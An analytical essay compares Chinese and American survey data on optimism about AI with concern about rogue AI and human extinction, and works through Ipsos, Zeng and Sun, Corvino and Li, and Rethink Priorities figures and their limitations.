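The Chinese public was more optimistic about AI than the American public, but not less afraid of losing control of it. The two countries were more than 40 points apart on the benefits question in both 2022 and 2026, yet concern about rogue AI was higher in China in two of these three years and about level in the third.

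The Chinese answers deserve somewhat less weight, though, because in 2023 more than a third of the same sample also thought an asteroid would probably hit the Earth in the coming year.

| Autumn of | China: rogue AI likely (%) | China: asteroid likely (%) | China: gap | US: rogue AI likely (%) | US: asteroid likely (%) | US: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
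| 2023 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 34 | 19 | 15 |

(The 2022 figures follow from the changes that Ipsos printed a year later, so rounding may put them a point out.)

Some of these people probably call any alarming event likely, or click through the list without much thought. The gap columns help discount their answers. If 32% expect a rogue AI and 17% expect an asteroid, at least 15% must expect the AI but not the asteroid. That minimum was the same in China and the United States in 2024 and almost the same in 2022, but lower in China in 2023.

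The 16-point fall in China between 2023 and 2024 is also weak evidence that people changed their minds about AI. Over the same year, the share who expected an asteroid strike fell by 19 points, and the share who expected a new pandemic fell by 12. The share who expected average global temperatures to rise went from 84% to 87%, so respondents hadn't simply stopped answering "likely". The later sample may have contained fewer careless respondents, or people may have felt calmer about disasters in general.

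Part of the 2024 result does support inferring low concern from optimism. In China, 61% called a rogue AI unlikely, compared with 46% in the United States, where many more people gave no view. The question's wording is also imprecise. A program that nobody can shut down is a loss of control, but "significant havoc" could mean a week of failed payments rather than mass death, and the one-year limit misses people who expect the danger later. Ipsos describes the havoc as global on one page of its results and as confined to the respondent's country on another.

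### Strong AI, with the dangers included

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has asked about human survival outright. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report 1,032 valid responses to an online questionnaire from May to July 2021. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across the board. Of the participants, 68% said that strong AI poses a risk to human existence, and 77% said that people should develop it. The minimum overlap is about 45%, so close to half of the sample must have held both views. (Participants could skip questions, which makes this approximate.)

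That finding is a direct counterexample to the idea that high optimism about AI means low concern about catastrophic risk. When Zeng and Sun asked an open question about the risks, participants most often mentioned that strong AI might be uncontrollable, and some wrote that machines could enslave or destroy humanity. When asked about the benefits, they mainly mentioned higher productivity and a more convenient life.

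Their level of worry is less clear. About 69% also thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, so at least 37% believed both that the risk existed and that harmony was possible. Many may have meant only that a disaster was possible. Someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both answer yes when asked whether it exists.

Most of the participants also doubted that strong AI would arrive before 2050. In 2021, the year of that survey, Gallup's help-or-harm question asked people in China about the next 20 years, up to 2041. Someone who shared the view of Zeng and Sun's typical participant could have told Gallup that AI would mostly help and still expected a threat to humanity a decade or two after that.

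The 68% comes from people who chose to take part, so it isn't a reliable figure for the Chinese public. The researchers posted the questionnaire openly and shared it among contacts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. About 29% of participants were AI scholars or developers, and another 27% worked in other natural sciences. Participants outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk, so a sample with fewer specialists might have given a higher figure. But people who volunteer for a questionnaire about strong AI, whatever their job, have probably thought about it more than the general public has.

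*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares participants in Germany and China, provides a smaller piece of evidence. The Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence among the riskier prospects, as risky as AI supervising private life. They rated misuse by criminals much riskier than either.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The most detailed Chinese evidence on catastrophic risk comes from students. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, covers 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li surveyed the students in April 2024, recruiting them through Treehole, a pair of online forums open only to current students, and paying each participant 3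 to 20 yuan (up to $2.80) through WeChat. About 60% of respondents were men, which is close to the researchers' estimate for the two universities.

Corvino and Li took some of their wording from an April 2023 survey of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents online and adjusted the results to match the US population. The shared wording makes the two surveys comparable on several points, though they were a year apart and their answer options differed.

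| | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more good than harm | 80% | 48% |
| Expect more harm than good | 7% | 31% |
| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 31% | 28% |
| Support a pause in AI development | 35% | 51% |
| Want government regulation of AI | 85% | 70% |
| AI's place among causes of human extinction | last | last |

The students were far more optimistic than the American adults but reported about as much everyday worry. The researchers used Rethink Priorities' exact wording for the worry question but added a neutral answer, which 20% of the students chose.

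Respondents in both samples ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters such as an asteroid impact, even though the samples differed by 32 points in optimism. A low rank does not mean that people consider the danger small. Someone who gives nuclear war a 20% chance of ending humanity would rank AI lower even if they gave it an alarming 10% chance.

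Asking people which cause of extinction is most likely can miss much of their concern about AI. Only 4% of American adults picked AI, but 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. At least 18% therefore took the possibility seriously but named another cause as likelier.

Extinction placed much higher in a second ranking, which covered only risks from AI. The students put surveillance and loss of privacy first, misinformation second and existential risk third. Existential risk came second when only first choices were counted. The two rankings are compatible. A student may think AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still care more about that possibility than about biased algorithms or wealth inequality, because so much more is at stake.

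Corvino and Li also asked how worried students were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". 17% were worried, 64% were not, and 19% were neutral or unsure. This is the best evidence that concern was low in this group. Rethink Priorities cites a similar question from a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, in which 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

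The students' figure is ambiguous, however, because the printed question is about worry, but the researchers report the results as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose such a threat. A student who thought the threat possible but remote might have answered either way.

Even in this group, optimism and fear overlapped. While 17% of the students were worried about the human race, only 7% expected AI to do more harm than good. So at least 10% of the students, more than half of those who were worried, did not expect more harm than good. At least 15% expected more good than harm and also supported a worldwide pause of six months or longer on large AI systems.

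Support for a pause depends heavily on who answers and what the question proposes. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation that Zeng founded, covers 566 people who answered an online questionnaire in the weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. According to Corvino and Li, 27% of them supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. But 91% agreed that every large model used in public-facing services should have to follow an ethics and safety framework. The respondents were not an average group either, since 92% had already heard of "giant AI models".

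Support for regulating AI does not necessarily reflect concern about extinction. Among the students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Someone could hold both views because of concerns about fraud, surveillance or autonomous weapons. Corvino and Li also point out that both answers match the government's preferences. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, so political caution could have affected their answers, most plausibly on these two questions.

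### Can students stand in for the public?

Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are young, highly educated and well placed to gain from AI. They may know more about it than most people, which could make them more or less worried. The survey also reached only students who used the forum and wanted to take part.

American surveys show how far elite students' views can differ from the public's. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of the 30-point difference may be due to the surveys' different dates. If China had a similar divide, its public would be considerably more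 worried than its elite students. But nobody has shown that it does, and the public there could instead be less worried than the students.

None of the Chinese figures is comparable with the 46% of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The students' 17% comes from a question on nearly the same subject, but it was put to students at two universities a year later. Zeng and Sun's 68% is higher, but it measures belief that a risk existed rather than concern about it, and their sample was self-selected and included many specialists. Ipsos put its rogue AI question to a broader group, but asked about a less extreme event and only about the next year.

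### Why the inference might still be partly right

A person who sees few harms of any kind from AI will probably think a catastrophe unlikely. Someone who trusts companies to test their products and the government to step in may also trust them with far more capable systems. If so, the benefits question roughly measures a general attitude toward AI, which includes how worried people are about catastrophe.

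Rethink Priorities found some evidence among Americans that optimism about AI goes with less concern. People who expected more harm than good from AI were much more likely to worry about it in daily life. Worry was more closely linked to expecting harm than to expecting extinction. But this everyday worry may be mostly about jobs and other ordinary harms, so the findings don't show that people who expect more good than harm dismiss the risk of extinction.

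The students' answers fit the inference better. The students were much more optimistic than American adults and apparently much less worried about the human race. With only two groups, though, a difference in age, education or nationality could explain both results. Corvino and Li have each student's answers to both questions, so they could check whether the optimists were less worried than the pessimists, which a comparison of the two national totals can't show.

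Ipsos data offer little evidence that people in more optimistic countries worry less about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2024, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI was only 3 points lower in Indonesia, one of the most optimistic countries in the survey, than in China. Yet that autumn 54% of Indonesians thought a rogue AI was likely to cause havoc within a year, compared with 20% in Poland and 17% in Hungary, two of the more sceptical countries, where far fewer people saw more benefits than drawbacks. Much of that difference comes from Indonesians being readier to call any disaster likely, since 48% of them also thought an asteroid strike likely. Subtracting each country's asteroid figure from its AI figure leaves 6 points in Indonesia, 9 in Poland and 8 in Hungary, which is almost no difference.
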